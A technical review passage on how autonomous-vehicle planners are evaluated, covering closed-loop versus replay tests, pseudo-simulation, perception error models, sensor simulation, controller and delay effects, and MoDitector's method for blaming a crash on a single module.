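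A replay test that compares the plan with a fixed recording cannot even measure how far the planner would get along its route, because the recorded car covers the same distance whichever planner is under test. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for driving through roadworks, tested two learned planners in CARLA and found similar overall scores of 0.65 and 0.63. One got further along its routes by driving more aggressively, and the other broke fewer rules. Replay could not have revealed the difference in progress.

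Open-loop results are probably more useful for comparing versions of one planner than for comparing different designs. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as researchers trained one family of planners with more data and computation. The relationship did not hold for other designs. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats NAVSIM scores as indirect evidence and recommends pairing them with a closed-loop test.

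### Pseudo-simulation

A planner that follows a recording never has to recover from its own mistakes. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues address part of this problem by preparing extra inputs in advance. Their method, now part of NAVSIM, first scores a four-second plan from a real recorded moment. It then gives the planner artificial camera images from several places where the car might be four seconds later, and scores a new four-second plan from each.

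The images come from Gaussian splatting, a technique that builds a three-dimensional model of a scene from photographs and renders it from new positions. The starting points are spaced around the place where the human driver ended up, every half metre to each side, up to 2 metres, and every 5 metres along the road. Neither the starting points nor the images depend on the planner under test, so everyone can use the same images.

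The planner's first decision then determines how much each starting point counts. If the plan ends at x̂, a starting point at xⁱ has the weight

wⁱ = exp(−‖xⁱ − x̂‖² / 2σ²)

Suppose only two starting points are nearby, one 0.1 metres from the end of the plan and the other 0.4 metres away. With the default σ² of 0.1 and distances in metres, their scores get weights of 68% and 32%. If the planner scores 1 from the nearer point and 0.5 from the other, its second-stage score is 0.84. The method multiplies this by the first-stage score, so a first-stage score of 0.9 gives a final score of about 0.76.

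Cao and colleagues compared the pseudo-simulation scores of 83 planners with their scores in closed-loop nuPlan simulations. A straight line fitted to the pseudo-simulation scores accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores. A line fitted to scores from a single stage accounted for 70%, while distance from the human's path had almost no relation to the closed-loop scores. Most of the improvement over the distance measure therefore came from scoring the consequences of plans, and the added starting points gave a smaller but useful gain. Pseudo-simulation runs the planner about 13 times per scenario, compared with 80 times for an eight-second closed-loop simulation.

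The 80% figure should be read with caution because the 83 planners were mostly variants of five basic designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 83 separate designs would. The planners also received the true positions of other road users. Pseudo-simulation and nuPlan score many of the same things and use the same formula for reactive traffic, so they may be wrong in the same ways. The researchers do not claim that their scores predict how well real cars perform.

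Another of their experiments shows why recovery should be tested separately. A learned camera-based planner scored 62.3 out of 100 on real images and 61.0 on artificial images from the same positions. When the artificial images came from the new starting points, its score fell to 44.2. The planner recognised roads and vehicles almost equally well in both sets of artificial images, so the drop came mainly from the car being somewhere a human driver would not have put it.

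Learned planners have improved since the 2024 nuPlan results. In March 2026, the best planner on the pseudo-simulation leaderboard was PDM-Closed, a rule-based system that receives the true positions of other road users. It scored 56.6, while DrivoR, a learned planner without that information, scored 54.5. Rule-based planners may not stay ahead of learned ones, but the reasons for the mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop scores still apply to both kinds of planner.

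### A scorer that rewarded a blind planner

The scoring software can also be faulty. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a NAVSIM scorer with a deliberately bad planner that drove straight ahead and received no information about other road users. The planner scored 79.6 out of 100, higher than the recorded human driving, which scored 74.0.

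The cause was a numerical error combined with a reasonable scoring rule. NAVSIM's newer score does not penalize a planner for breaking a rule if the human driver broke it in the same scene, for example by crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. The scorer runs the planner's and the human's trajectories through the same calculation before checking them. With one set of software versions, this calculation was unstable and often sent the simulated car kilometres off the road. The human driver then appeared to have broken the rules in almost every scene, so the scorer did not penalize the blind planner for breaking them.

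When the researchers avoided the faulty calculation for both trajectories, the human driving scored 88.9 and the blind planner scored 13.3. In a smaller set of 450 scenes, replacing only the unstable part of the calculation also put the blind planners back in last place, with the forgiveness rule still in force. The finding applies to a particular software set-up and a single-stage version of the test, not to the official leaderboard. Cao and colleagues had already warned that scores could change between software versions, and discouraged reporting results from unofficial ones.

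Wei and colleagues recommend running a blind planner through any scorer before using that scorer to support claims about defensive driving. The check takes little effort, and a scorer that ranks the blind planner above competent ones fails, whatever the cause. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a scorer can rank a blind planner last and still incorrectly rank the planners that engineers want to compare.

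## Experiments that give planners realistic perception errors

To test a planner in a scenario that nobody has recorded, an engineer can use a perception error model, which turns the true scene into the kind of imperfect description a real perception module would give. *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared several such models by checking whether planners responded to their output as they did to real perception.

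The researchers, most of whom worked at Uber's self-driving group, had LiDAR recordings of city traffic, with labels that gave the true position and path of each road user. This let them give a planner two descriptions of the same moment, one from a real system that handled both perception and prediction, and one from an error model that received only the labels and, in the best version, the map. The closer the two resulting plans were, the more realistic the error model was.

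The main test used two planners and 1,000 recordings of 25 seconds each. The adaptive cruise control (ACC) planner follows the car ahead, and PLT, a learned planner, chooses both a manoeuvre and a trajectory. The perception system dates from 2020, so its error rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the method still applies.

### Five models of perception

| Model | What it does to the true scene |
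|---|---|
| NoNoise | Leaves it unchanged |
| GaussianNoise | Adds random errors from a single bell curve to each object's position, size, heading and future path, and removes objects at random as often as the real system missed them |
| MultimodalNoise | Does the same, but with a mixture of eight bell curves fitted to the real system's errors |
| ActorNoise | Uses a neural network to predict each object's errors, and its chance of being missed, from its size, position and movement |
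| ContextNoise | Uses a neural network that receives the whole scene from above, including the map and the areas hidden from the sensors, and produces a new list of objects |

NoNoise gives the planner more information than perfect perception would, because it also includes the path every road user will actually take over the next three seconds.

ContextNoise is the only one of the five that can report an object that doesn't exist. It can also learn that the real system often misses a pedestrian behind a parked van. In one recording, the real system reported some partly hidden pedestrians as a parked vehicle, and ContextNoise made the same mistake. In another, both predicted that a car would go straight when it was about to turn right.

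### Missed collisions and false alarms

The researchers followed each plan for three seconds and recorded a collision if it hit an obstacle. They then used two measures to compare the collisions found with an error model and those found with real perception.

Suppose a planner has collisions in 10 scenarios when it receives real perception outputs. With an error model, it has collisions in 8 of those scenarios and in 6 others. The recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The overlap also includes the 6 false alarms in the denominator, so it is 8 out of 16, or 50%.

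| Model | PLT recall | PLT overlap | ACC recall | ACC overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoNoise | 58.2% | 52.9% | 32.4% | 52.9% |
| GaussianNoise | 92.7% | 34.5% | 96.7% | 36.5% |
| MultimodalNoise | 93.6% | 25.2% | 96.7% | 36.5% |
| ActorNoise | 63.6% | 57.6% | 66.3% | 58.6% |
| ContextNoise | 74.3% | 65.1% | 74.1% | 61.3% |

The 32.4% for the ACC planner is doubtful. Overlap can't be higher than recall, because it divides the same number of collisions by a total that is at least as large. On a separate set of recordings, NoNoise had a recall of 53.3% and an overlap of 52.3% for this planner, which is possible. Even at 53.3% recall, a test with perfect inputs missed almost half of the collisions.

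For every 100 collisions that PLT has with real perception, GaussianNoise finds about 93 and adds about 169 false alarms, while ContextNoise finds about 74 and adds about 14. An engineer looking for situations to investigate might accept the false alarms, but GaussianNoise would be a poor way to estimate how often the planner collides, since it gives more than two and a half times the true number.

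NoNoise finds about 58 of the 100 and adds about 10 false alarms, which are collisions that occur with perfect inputs but not with real ones. A planner can therefore fail a test with perfect inputs when the complete driving system would have planned safely.

Random noise also made the plans less realistic than no noise did. With GaussianNoise, PLT's plan after three seconds was on average 15.9 centimetres from the plan it made with real perception, compared with 9.5 with NoNoise and 5.6 with ContextNoise. Fitting the noise to real errors, as MultimodalNoise does, didn't help. The likely reason is that both random models spread their errors evenly over all objects, while a real system makes most of its errors on particular objects, such as partly hidden ones.

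Wong and colleagues also tried ContextNoise, without retraining it, on 500 recordings of staged situations at a test track. It found 90.4% of PLT's collisions, compared with 72.8% for NoNoise, so the model was useful beyond the ordinary traffic it was trained on.

No car, real or simulated, followed any of these plans. The perception system also ran without its tracker, and the comparison treated each moment separately. So the experiment can't show what happens when an object stays missing while the car keeps moving.

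### How long an object stays missing

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2020) replaced the perception module of Apollo 3.5 with error models and ran the rest of the system in closed loop in a simulator, at least 30 times per experiment. They describe a full error model as having three parts: how errors vary over time, how they depend on where an object is relative to the sensors, and how they depend on conditions such as fog or darkness. Their experiments focused on the first part.

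In one scenario, Apollo followed another car towards a red light. The error model switched at random between reporting the car and omitting it, and the researchers varied both the detection rate, which is the share of time the car was reported, and the length of the gaps. The detection rate is 75% whether the car is reported for 0.6 seconds and then missing for 0.2, or reported for 6 seconds and then missing for 2. But at 15 metres per second, the self-driving car covers 3 metres during the short gap and 30 metres during the long one.

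The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. If the gaps were short enough, Apollo could avoid a collision even when it rarely detected the other car.

Two further scenarios involved a pedestrian. When the pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, Apollo failed even with perfect perception. When the pedestrian walked across the road, random errors in the reported position made little difference to safety, even with a standard deviation of 12% of the distance. But Apollo became less safe when the error model always reported the exact position but sometimes treated the pedestrian as a new object. As the chance of this approached 50% per frame, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake.

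An error model that only shifts positions would miss this failure. The nuPlan experiment with degraded perception has the same weakness. Karnchanachari and colleagues added noise to the size, position and heading of each road user. They based the amount of noise on how far detections made during a drive differ from nuPlan's corrected ones. UrbanDriver's closed-loop score fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. A version trained on noisy data fell less, from 0.60 to 0.59, but scored lower both with and without the noise. The noise model produced no missing or false objects, so these small losses are weak evidence of how the planner would cope with them.

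Simple error models are still common. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) says they are appealing because they make a simulation more realistic with little computation. A related paper, *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), combines random jumps, measurement noise and a bounded bias, which at least allows for errors that persist. *Mind the Noise* (2026), a study of prediction, sets the standard deviation of position errors at 0.1% of the distance, or 5 centimetres for an object 50 metres away, and makes detection depend on distance. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) also adds chosen errors to the true scene, which it presents as a way to compare testing methods, not as a replacement for a realistic simulator.

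### Small errors that cause collisions

Random sampling from an error model can miss dangerous errors, even when the model is fitted to a real detector. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, using two planners in five simulated scenarios. They fitted an error model to a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data, then adjusted the driving system until 100 random samples in each scenario produced no collision.

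The researchers then searched for adversarial perception errors, which make the planner fail even though the perception output scores well on standard measures. They found some in every scenario. Most of the failing inputs scored higher than 99% of the detector's own results on real recordings. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, one missed detection out of 390 and position errors averaging 6 centimetres were enough to cause a collision, even though the perception score was 0.98 out of 1.

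Following a car in the same lane was harder to disrupt. The best-scoring failure in that scenario had 148 missed detections out of 475 and a score of 0.81.

These failures may be rare. When the researchers made small random changes to a failing input, the collision often disappeared while the perception score stayed high. But 100 runs without a collision can't rule out a fairly high risk. If the chance of a collision were 3% per run, a tester would still see no collisions in 100 runs about one time in 20.

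Many of the failing inputs were quite likely under the error model. Their total probability also depends on how many similar inputs fail, and Sadeghi and colleagues say that nobody can calculate it in practice. They argue for searching directly for the worst errors because an error model can never be completely reliable. Such a search can reveal a weakness in the planner, but not how often a car would encounter it.

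### Measuring an error by its cost to the plan

If a high perception score doesn't guarantee a safe plan, one alternative is to judge perception errors by their effect on the planner's decision, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* does this for planners that give each possible action a score. Let a* be the best action in the true scene p, let a be an alternative, and let q be the scene that perception reports. If U is the expected score of an action, the effect of the error on the choice between a* and a is

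Δ = [U(q, a*) − U(q, a)] − [U(p, a*) − U(p, a)]

A negative Δ means that the error makes the right action look worse compared with the alternative. The final measure is the lowest Δ over all the alternatives.

In the paper's example, a car 2 metres wide is on a road 6 metres wide, with a traffic cone between 2 and 3 metres to the left of the car's centre line. The car can drive on, which scores −10 if it hits the cone and 0 if it doesn't, or brake hard, which always scores −5. In the true scene, driving on is better by 5 points. If perception places the cone between 0 and 1 metre to the left, driving on looks worse by 5 points, so Δ is −10. If perception instead places it between 2 and 3 metres to the right, Δ is 0. The second position error is larger, at 5 metres instead of 2, but it doesn't affect the decision.

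The measure can also identify errors that a simple distance rule would misjudge. In one example, a car travelling at 14 metres per second needed about 30 metres to stop, and a stationary obstacle was removed from its input. Missing the obstacle at 30 metres was worse than missing it at 20, because at 20 metres the car would have hit it even if it had detected it.

An earlier measure, PKL, scores a perception error by how much it changes the planner's output. This can be misleading, because a large detour around a cone that doesn't exist may be harmless, while a slight change of course may lead into a real one. Ten drivers judged which perception error was worse in 258 pairs of scenarios that the new measure ranked differently from other measures. The drivers agreed with the new measure in 61% of the pairs where its ranking differed from PKL's, and in 82% of those where it differed from that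 of the nuScenes dataset's standard detection score. This supports the new measure as a guide to severity, though the drivers' opinions are not evidence about actual crashes.

The result depends on the planner. If the planner's scoring gives too little weight to collisions, the measure will also rate dangerous errors as minor. The researchers acknowledge that scores can be compared only when they come from the same planner, and they recommend validating the planner first.

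A more recent experiment used real detector outputs to test whether better perception leads to better decisions. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector on images at low and high resolution, gave both outputs to the same decision rule, and calculated

V = loss with the low-resolution output − loss with the high-resolution output

In the main test, the decision rule was a simple braking controller, and the loss penalized braking too little, braking unnecessarily and changing commands. V is positive if the better images led to a better decision.

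In two of the examples, the higher resolution revealed a bus that the detector had missed. In one, the bus was in the car's path and the controller correctly slowed down. In the other, the bus was outside the path, but the detector placed it inside and the controller braked hard unnecessarily.

Across 850 recorded scenes, the higher resolution changed the loss in 2,893 of 34,149 frames and made it worse in 46.9% of those. It also changed the safety loss of PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from nuPlan, in 45 of 1,440 situations and made it worse in 20. The IDM planner's safety loss changed in only 5 situations, so the effect of the same perception errors can depend heavily on the planner.

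These figures describe single decisions. When Cong and Luong continued 70 of the PDM-Closed cases for eight seconds in closed loop, the direction of the effect matched the single-decision result in only 40 of them. That isn't distinguishable from chance, so the effect measured on one plan may not predict the effect on the whole drive.

### Running real perception on simulated sensor data

A tester can simulate the sensors and run the real perception module on their output, instead of imitating the module's errors. Traditional simulators use artificial graphics, which can cause errors that a real camera image would not. Learned sensor simulation uses recordings of real streets to produce more realistic images. Some of these simulators reconstruct a recorded scene, for example with Gaussian splatting, and others generate new video.

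*Cam2Sim* (2026) compared ordinary simulator graphics and images from Gaussian splatting with a real drive. A learned driving model completed the scenario in none of its three runs with the simulator graphics. It completed all three runs with the Gaussian splatting images and stayed closer to the real car's path. The experiment is small and preliminary, but it shows that unrealistic images can make a driving system look worse than it is.

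Other experiments give a planner real and simulated versions of the same moment. *RealEngine* (2025) reports that simulated camera and LiDAR data changed planning scores by about 1%. *DecoupleGS* (2026) found larger differences with UniAD, a learned driving system with its own perception and planning. UniAD's average planning error was 0.76 metres on real images, 0.82 on images from the DecoupleGS simulator, and between 0.94 and 1.15 on images from three other simulators, of which RealEngine produced the largest error. The two papers used different measures, and each tested its own simulator, so a comparison by an independent group would be more convincing.

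An average error can also stay the same while individual plans change. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) therefore compared the plans directly. After four seconds, the plans' endpoints were a median of 0.15 metres apart, and the planner made the same decision to go or stop in 99.0% of frames. This is close agreement, but the comparison used images from positions that a real car had occupied. A planner that drives differently will need images from other positions, where the simulator has less information.

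*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) has the most relevant design for a modular system. The researchers simulated 50 short drives in which the car followed a vehicle or responded to one that cut in. They simulated the drives once with the car's real perception module processing simulated sensor data, and once with adjusted results from the original drive in place of perception. Both versions used the same traffic and vehicle simulators. The trajectories drifted from the original drive by similar amounts, which suggests that the simulated sensors added little error in these scenarios.

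Learned simulation has therefore narrowed the gap, at least for camera images of ordinary traffic. Researchers have studied other sensors less. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) collected studies on differences between simulated and real driving. Of those on perception, 56 concerned cameras alone, 23 LiDAR and 10 radar.

### Planners that change places

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested sixteen rule-based planners in nuPlan and HUGSIM. In nuPlan, the planners received the true positions of other road users and a detailed map. In HUGSIM, a simulator that uses Gaussian splatting, they instead received the output of UniAD's perception and had no map.

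The planner that scored best on the main nuPlan test came seventh in HUGSIM, and the planner that scored best in HUGSIM came tenth on the nuPlan test. Across all sixteen planners, the rank correlation between the published scores is only about 0.1. Perception errors can't explain all of this, because the scenarios, maps, scoring and planner settings also differed. But the result is a good reason not to choose a planner for a real car based only on its score with perfect perception.

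The experiment also tried to separate planning failures from perception failures. UniAD's own planner hit another car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best rule-based planner completed the route with the same perception module. Look attributes these 31 crashes to UniAD's planner. The runs show that a different planner could have avoided the crashes, but perception may still have contributed, because the two planners drove differently and so received different images. In another 131 runs, both planners hit a car, and Look could not determine which module was at fault.

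Running the same planners in HUGSIM with the true positions of other cars would help separate planning failures from perception failures, and *Look* proposes this as future work. *MoDitector* instead checks the plan against the objects that perception reported, so that the planner isn't blamed for failing to account for an object it never received. HUGSIM's score is based mostly on the planned positions rather than the car's actual motion, so even these tests with realistic perception reveal little about tracking error.

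### When the perception module changes

An error model describes one version of a perception system. Suppose a detector misses a stopped lorry in 20 out of 100 frames, but never twice in a row. An updated detector misses it in 10 frames, all of them consecutive. The detection rate has improved from 80% to 90%, but at ten frames a second, the longest gap has grown from 0.1 seconds to one second. At 15 metres per second, the car now travels 15 metres without detecting the lorry, instead of 1.5. A planner could pass every test with an error model of the old detector and still crash with the new one. The new detector would violate a contract that limited the length of the gaps, despite its better average.

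Cong and Luong found that a small difference in overall performance can hide changes like this. In two cases, they replaced a detector with another that found almost the same share of objects. Among the frames where the replacement changed the braking loss, the loss got worse in 45.5% in one case and 52.4% in the other.

Engineers therefore have to validate an error model again whenever perception changes. They can repeat Wong and colleagues' comparison by running the new perception module on labelled recordings and checking whether the planner produces the same plans from the module's output as from the error model's. If the plans differ too much, engineers must retrain the error model.

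Retraining may not take much data for common objects. When ContextNoise was trained on 125 recordings instead of 2,500, its overlap for PLT's collisions on the validation recordings was 64.9%, compared with 74.9% for the full set and 58.5% for NoNoise. Cyclists were rarer and needed far more data. Even with a quarter of the recordings, ContextNoise was worse than NoNoise at reproducing the real system's predictions of where cyclists would go. An error model can therefore seem good enough for traffic overall but still be unrealistic for cyclists, who are among the most vulnerable road users.

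Learned sensor simulation avoids this retraining because the new perception module can process the simulated data directly. But flaws in the simulated images that didn't affect the old module may affect the new one, so engineers still have to compare its output on real and simulated versions of the same scenes.

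## Whole-system experiments on tracking error and on which module failed

Far more researchers have studied perception errors than have studied what happens after the planner, in the controller, the brakes, the steering and the delays between them.

### Small errors that add up to a collision

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems against Sensor and Actuator Error Combinations* (2014), Minnerup and Knoll tested a planner and its controller together in a simulator. In their main scenario, the car had to reverse through a passage 3.2 metres wide. The planner found a path that kept the required safety distances. The simulator then made the car's estimated position jump by 0.1 metres to either side, an error the positioning system's supplier had said could occur.

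A constant error of 0.1 metres in the car's estimated position did not cause a collision, but an error that switched from left to right did. While the estimate was too far left, the controller steered right to compensate. When the error switched sides, the controller steered back left, which turned the car far enough to hit a wall. In another case, the car hit a small obstacle only if the error began at one particular moment. The planner did not replan continuously in these tests, so the collisions show what can happen when a car follows a single acceptable path.

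Such collisions are hard to find because the number of possible error sequences grows quickly with the length of the manoeuvre. With three possible errors in each second, a 20-second manoeuvre has about 3.5 billion sequences. Minnerup and Knoll saved the state of the whole simulation after each second and tried every error from that state. When several sequences led to almost the same position and heading, they continued only one of them. This reduced the work to 4,414 one-second segments, which an ordinary computer ran in 173 seconds.

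The shortcut can also make the search miss a collision, because two cars in the same position may have controllers with different internal states. A search that finds no collision therefore does not prove safety. Minnerup and Knoll list late braking and wrong steering angles among the errors their method could include, but they tested only the position jumps.

### The same plan with a different controller

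The simplest way to measure the effect of control is to keep the plan fixed and change the controller. *CaRL* (2025) did this with the human driver's recorded trajectory, which Dauner and colleagues had also tested in nuPlan. With recorded traffic, a more accurate controller raised the score from 93.5 to 96.2 out of 100, and moving the car exactly along the trajectory added another 0.15. Tracking error therefore caused a little under half of the 6.5 points lost with the original controller.

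A test that assumes perfect tracking can let a planner cheat by planning motions that a car could not make. nuPlan does not check whether a car could physically follow the planner's trajectory, and Karnchanachari and colleagues require a controller partly to prevent this cheating.

A more sophisticated controller can also make the driving worse. *Beyond Planning* (2026) compared several controllers in Bench2Drive with learned planners that performed equally well under a standard controller. One controller, which calculated the car's motion over the next two seconds before choosing its commands, gave the most comfortable ride but a much lower driving score. Most of its failures were in overtaking. *Beyond Planning* attributes this to noise in the later points of the planned trajectories, which the simpler controller mostly ignored. In the nuPlan experiment by Dauner and colleagues, changing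 the later points had no effect on closed-loop driving. The effect of a fault in that part of a plan therefore depends on the controller, which a planner test leaves out.

A controller can also hide a planner's faults, so a poor planner can pass a system test. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes overrides the steering that the planned trajectory calls for. Removing the override reduced the driving score of the learned system UniAD from 53.4 to 19.8, and its success rate fell to zero. The score of VAD, another learned system, stayed at about 52. With the override in place, the two systems had seemed equally good.

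Saeed, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation*, varied both modules on a physical vehicle. They combined two planners with three controllers and ran each pair five times on a one-tenth-scale car and five times in a matching simulation. Hybrid A\*, one of the planners, respects the car's minimum turning radius, while NavFn ignores it. The car followed a single path in each run, without replanning, and motion-capture cameras measured its position. The table gives the root-mean-square distance between the car and the path:

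| Controller | Simulation, Hybrid A\* | Simulation, NavFn | Real car, Hybrid A\* | Real car, NavFn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated Pure Pursuit | 4.8 cm | 5.5 cm | 5.7 cm | 7.0 cm |
| Stanley | 4.8 cm | 4.7 cm | 4.5 cm | 3.4 cm |
| Vector Pursuit | 18.4 cm | 12.4 cm | 9.4 cm | 14.4 cm |

When the real car followed NavFn's paths, its tracking error was about four times as large with the worst controller as with the best. The simulation ranked the controllers well but predicted the effect of changing the planner poorly. In simulation, Vector Pursuit followed NavFn's path more closely than Hybrid A\*'s. On the real car, it followed Hybrid A\*'s more closely on average, although five runs are too few to be sure of the difference.

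The results for smoothness were clearer. Saeed and colleagues measured how abruptly the commanded turning rate changed. Switching planners changed this measure by at most 0.03 radians per second squared in simulation, but by 0.14 to 0.84 on the real car. Speed probably explains part of the difference. The simulated car drove at exactly the commanded speed, while the real one drove faster, especially with Hybrid A\*. In Apollo's SimControl, the car also drives at exactly the commanded speed.

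### The same planner with a longer delay

*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent experiment on delay. It used a full-size electric van driven with LTF, a learned model that turns images from three cameras into a four-second trajectory. The researchers held each finished trajectory for a set time before passing it to the controller. The safety driver did not know which setting was in use.

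| Added delay | Median age of the plan in use | Trips completed | Steering-wheel speed (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 s | 5 of 5 | 25 degrees/s |
| 0.5 s | 1.59 s | 3 of 3 | 27 degrees/s |
| 1.0 s | 2.34 s | 3 of 3 | 40 degrees/s |
| 2.0 s | 3.88 s | 0 of 2 | 80 degrees/s |

With one second of added delay, the safety driver felt the steering jerk. With two seconds, the controller had no valid plan 44% of the time, the steering wheel swung further and further, and the van left its lane. The model was the same on every trip, so testing its plans alone could not have distinguished the successful trips from the failed ones. However, the van never exceeded 4 metres per second, and the route was only 143 metres long with one turn. At 15 metres per second, a car would cover about 24 metres during the 1.59 seconds that the van tolerated easily.

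Timing the model alone would have missed most of the delay. LTF computed a plan in about 0.06 seconds, but the plan was ready 0.77 seconds after the oldest of its camera images. Most of the difference came from waiting for an image from one of the side cameras.

The effect of a delay also depends on what the controller does while it waits for a new plan. The van's controller had each plan's age and compared the plan with the van's current position 100 times a second. In a separate simulation, Huang and colleagues repeated the last steering and pedal commands whenever a plan was late. With a deadline of 0.5 seconds, SimLingo, a learned model that takes about 0.6 seconds to respond, collided on 80% to 90% of routes. By contrast, the collision rate stayed near normal when the researchers froze the camera input for up to three seconds but let the model replan from the car's current speed and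 position.

A test on the van also compared the two ways of handling old plans, using a slower model called DriveVA. The safety driver took over three times in 6.1 minutes when the controller tracked the plan, and four times in 7.4 minutes when it repeated commands. Seven takeovers are too few to show a difference. A rater who did not know which controller was in use blamed an outdated command for only one of them.

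*SWIFT* (2026) measured the effect of delay on another model over 660 Bench2Drive runs per setting. The driving score fell from 75.6 with a delay of 0.1 seconds to 50.2 with 0.5 seconds and 11.3 with one second. The simulated car repeated its previous commands during the delay, and the model made no new decision until the delayed command had taken effect. A longer delay therefore also meant fewer decisions, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

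Real vehicles can add delays much longer than a planning simulator's defaults. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose AI models drove a Toyota Corolla. The steering took a median of 1.9 seconds to complete 90% of a change while the car was rolling and 4.0 seconds when it started from rest. These figures come from one converted car, but they show why a single fixed delay can be a poor model of a vehicle.

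The evidence on tracking error is still thin. None of these experiments changes the controller or the brakes in a full-size car at ordinary traffic speeds while keeping a conventional planner fixed. *CAPE* (2026) tests controllers with several learned vehicle models, but it measures how well they follow a given reference, not whether a planner test would have given the right result. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* found a similar weakness in the wider literature. Of the 235 studies it reviewed, only 61 reported more than one type of measurement among sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes, and even those did not establish which differences from reality had changed a test result.

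### How MoDitector measures each module's error

After a collision in a system test, an engineer has to find out which module needs repair. *MoDitector* searches for collisions in which only one module made an error. The researchers applied it to Pylot, an open-source modular driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The simulator provides the true scene, so MoDitector can check each module's output separately:

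| Module | Error measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Mismatch between the reported and true outlines of objects, weighted by distance | 0.5 |
| Prediction | Largest distance between an object's predicted and true paths, after correcting for perception's error and weighting by distance | 0.1 |
| Planning | Number of overlaps between the car's planned positions and the predicted positions of reported objects | 0 |
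| Control | Difference between planned and actual position, plus difference between planned and actual velocity | 0.05 |

Each measure is meant to avoid blaming a module for faults in its input. If perception reports a car half a metre too far to the left, MoDitector shifts the car's true path by the same amount before checking the prediction. It then checks the planner against the objects and paths the planner received.

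For control, the measure is

‖planned position − actual position‖ + ‖planned velocity − actual velocity‖

at the next time step. Suppose the plan calls for the car to slow by 0.3 metres per second during that step, but late brakes leave its speed unchanged. The error is then at least 0.3, six times the threshold. This is the tracking error that a planner test leaves out, but the measure doesn't distinguish a faulty controller from slow brakes.

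MoDitector attributes a collision to a module if, in the last half second before the collision, that module's error exceeded its threshold at least once and no other module's did. To find collisions attributable to a target module, it scores each scenario by taking that module's error and subtracting both the average error of the other modules and the smallest distance between the car and another object. It makes small changes to scenarios with high scores and larger changes to the rest.

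The researchers started from four situations: joining a motorway, leaving one, and turning left and right at junctions without signals. They compared MoDitector with random testing and two existing search methods, AVFuzzer and BehAVExplor. Each run lasted three hours, and the table gives the average number of collisions over three runs, added up across the four situations:

| Module blamed | MoDitector | Best other method |
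|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | 18.3 |
| Prediction | 75.3 | 25.3 |
| Planning | 71.7 | 34.3 |
| Control | 14.3 | 7.0 |

Random testing found 34.0 collisions attributed to the planner and BehAVExplor found 34.3, so a general search for dangerous situations did little more than random testing to expose planning faults. Because the scenarios varied traffic and weather but not the vehicle's load or brakes, the low figures for control don't show that control is usually reliable.

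### Module errors and collisions

Before building MoDitector, the researchers tested how often an error in one module leads to a failure of the whole system. They took 100 scenarios in which Pylot had driven normally and added random errors to one module's output at a time. They repeated each experiment three times:

| Module | Small errors | Medium errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | up to 10%: 3% of runs failed | up to 20%: 4% | up to 50%: 19% |
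| Prediction | up to 0.1 m: 1% | up to 0.5 m: 17% | up to 1 m: 45% |
| Planning | up to 0.1 m: 3% | up to 0.2 m: 15% | up to 0.5 m: 31% |

The figure for medium perception errors is the average of the three repetitions. The paper prints 6%, which does not match them.

The researchers conclude that a driving system can often tolerate errors in its modules. That is true of the smallest errors, but randomly shifting the planned points by at most 20 centimetres made about one run in seven fail. Many planner tests would treat such a shift as harmless. The rate may be lower in ordinary traffic, because the 100 scenarios came from searches for dangerous situations and probably left the car little room. But a steady shift of the same size could be worse than a random one.

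The researchers also ran AVFuzzer and BehAVExplor for six hours per starting situation and applied MoDitector's blame rule to the collisions. The rule did not attribute 47 of AVFuzzer's 98 collisions, or 190 of BehAVExplor's 265, to any single module. In most of these cases, several modules had made errors before the impact. It attributed 23 of AVFuzzer's collisions to the planner alone, but only 9 of BehAVExplor's.

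### Problems with the blame rule

These counts depend heavily on the thresholds. If an object is close, a prediction that is wrong by slightly more than 0.1 metres counts as an error, yet prediction errors of up to 0.1 metres caused only 1% of runs to fail in the noise experiment. A collision that the planner caused will therefore not be attributed to a single module if prediction was also slightly wrong.

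The perception measure has a more basic flaw. As the paper prints it, the formula is

error = 1 − (1/N) Σ [(D − dₙ)/D × overlapₙ]

where N is the number of detected objects, D is the range of perception, and dₙ is the distance to object n. The overlap is 1 if the reported outline matches the true one exactly. Suppose perception detects one object perfectly at 60% of its range. The distance weight is 0.4, so the error is 0.6, which exceeds the threshold. If the software follows this formula, it will report perception errors where there are none, and that may explain some of the collisions without a single culprit.

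A vehicle that perception misses completely creates the opposite problem. The formula covers only detected objects, so the missed vehicle doesn't increase the perception error. The planner also has no error because the vehicle was never in its input. If the self-driving car hits that vehicle, MoDitector may report no error in any module.

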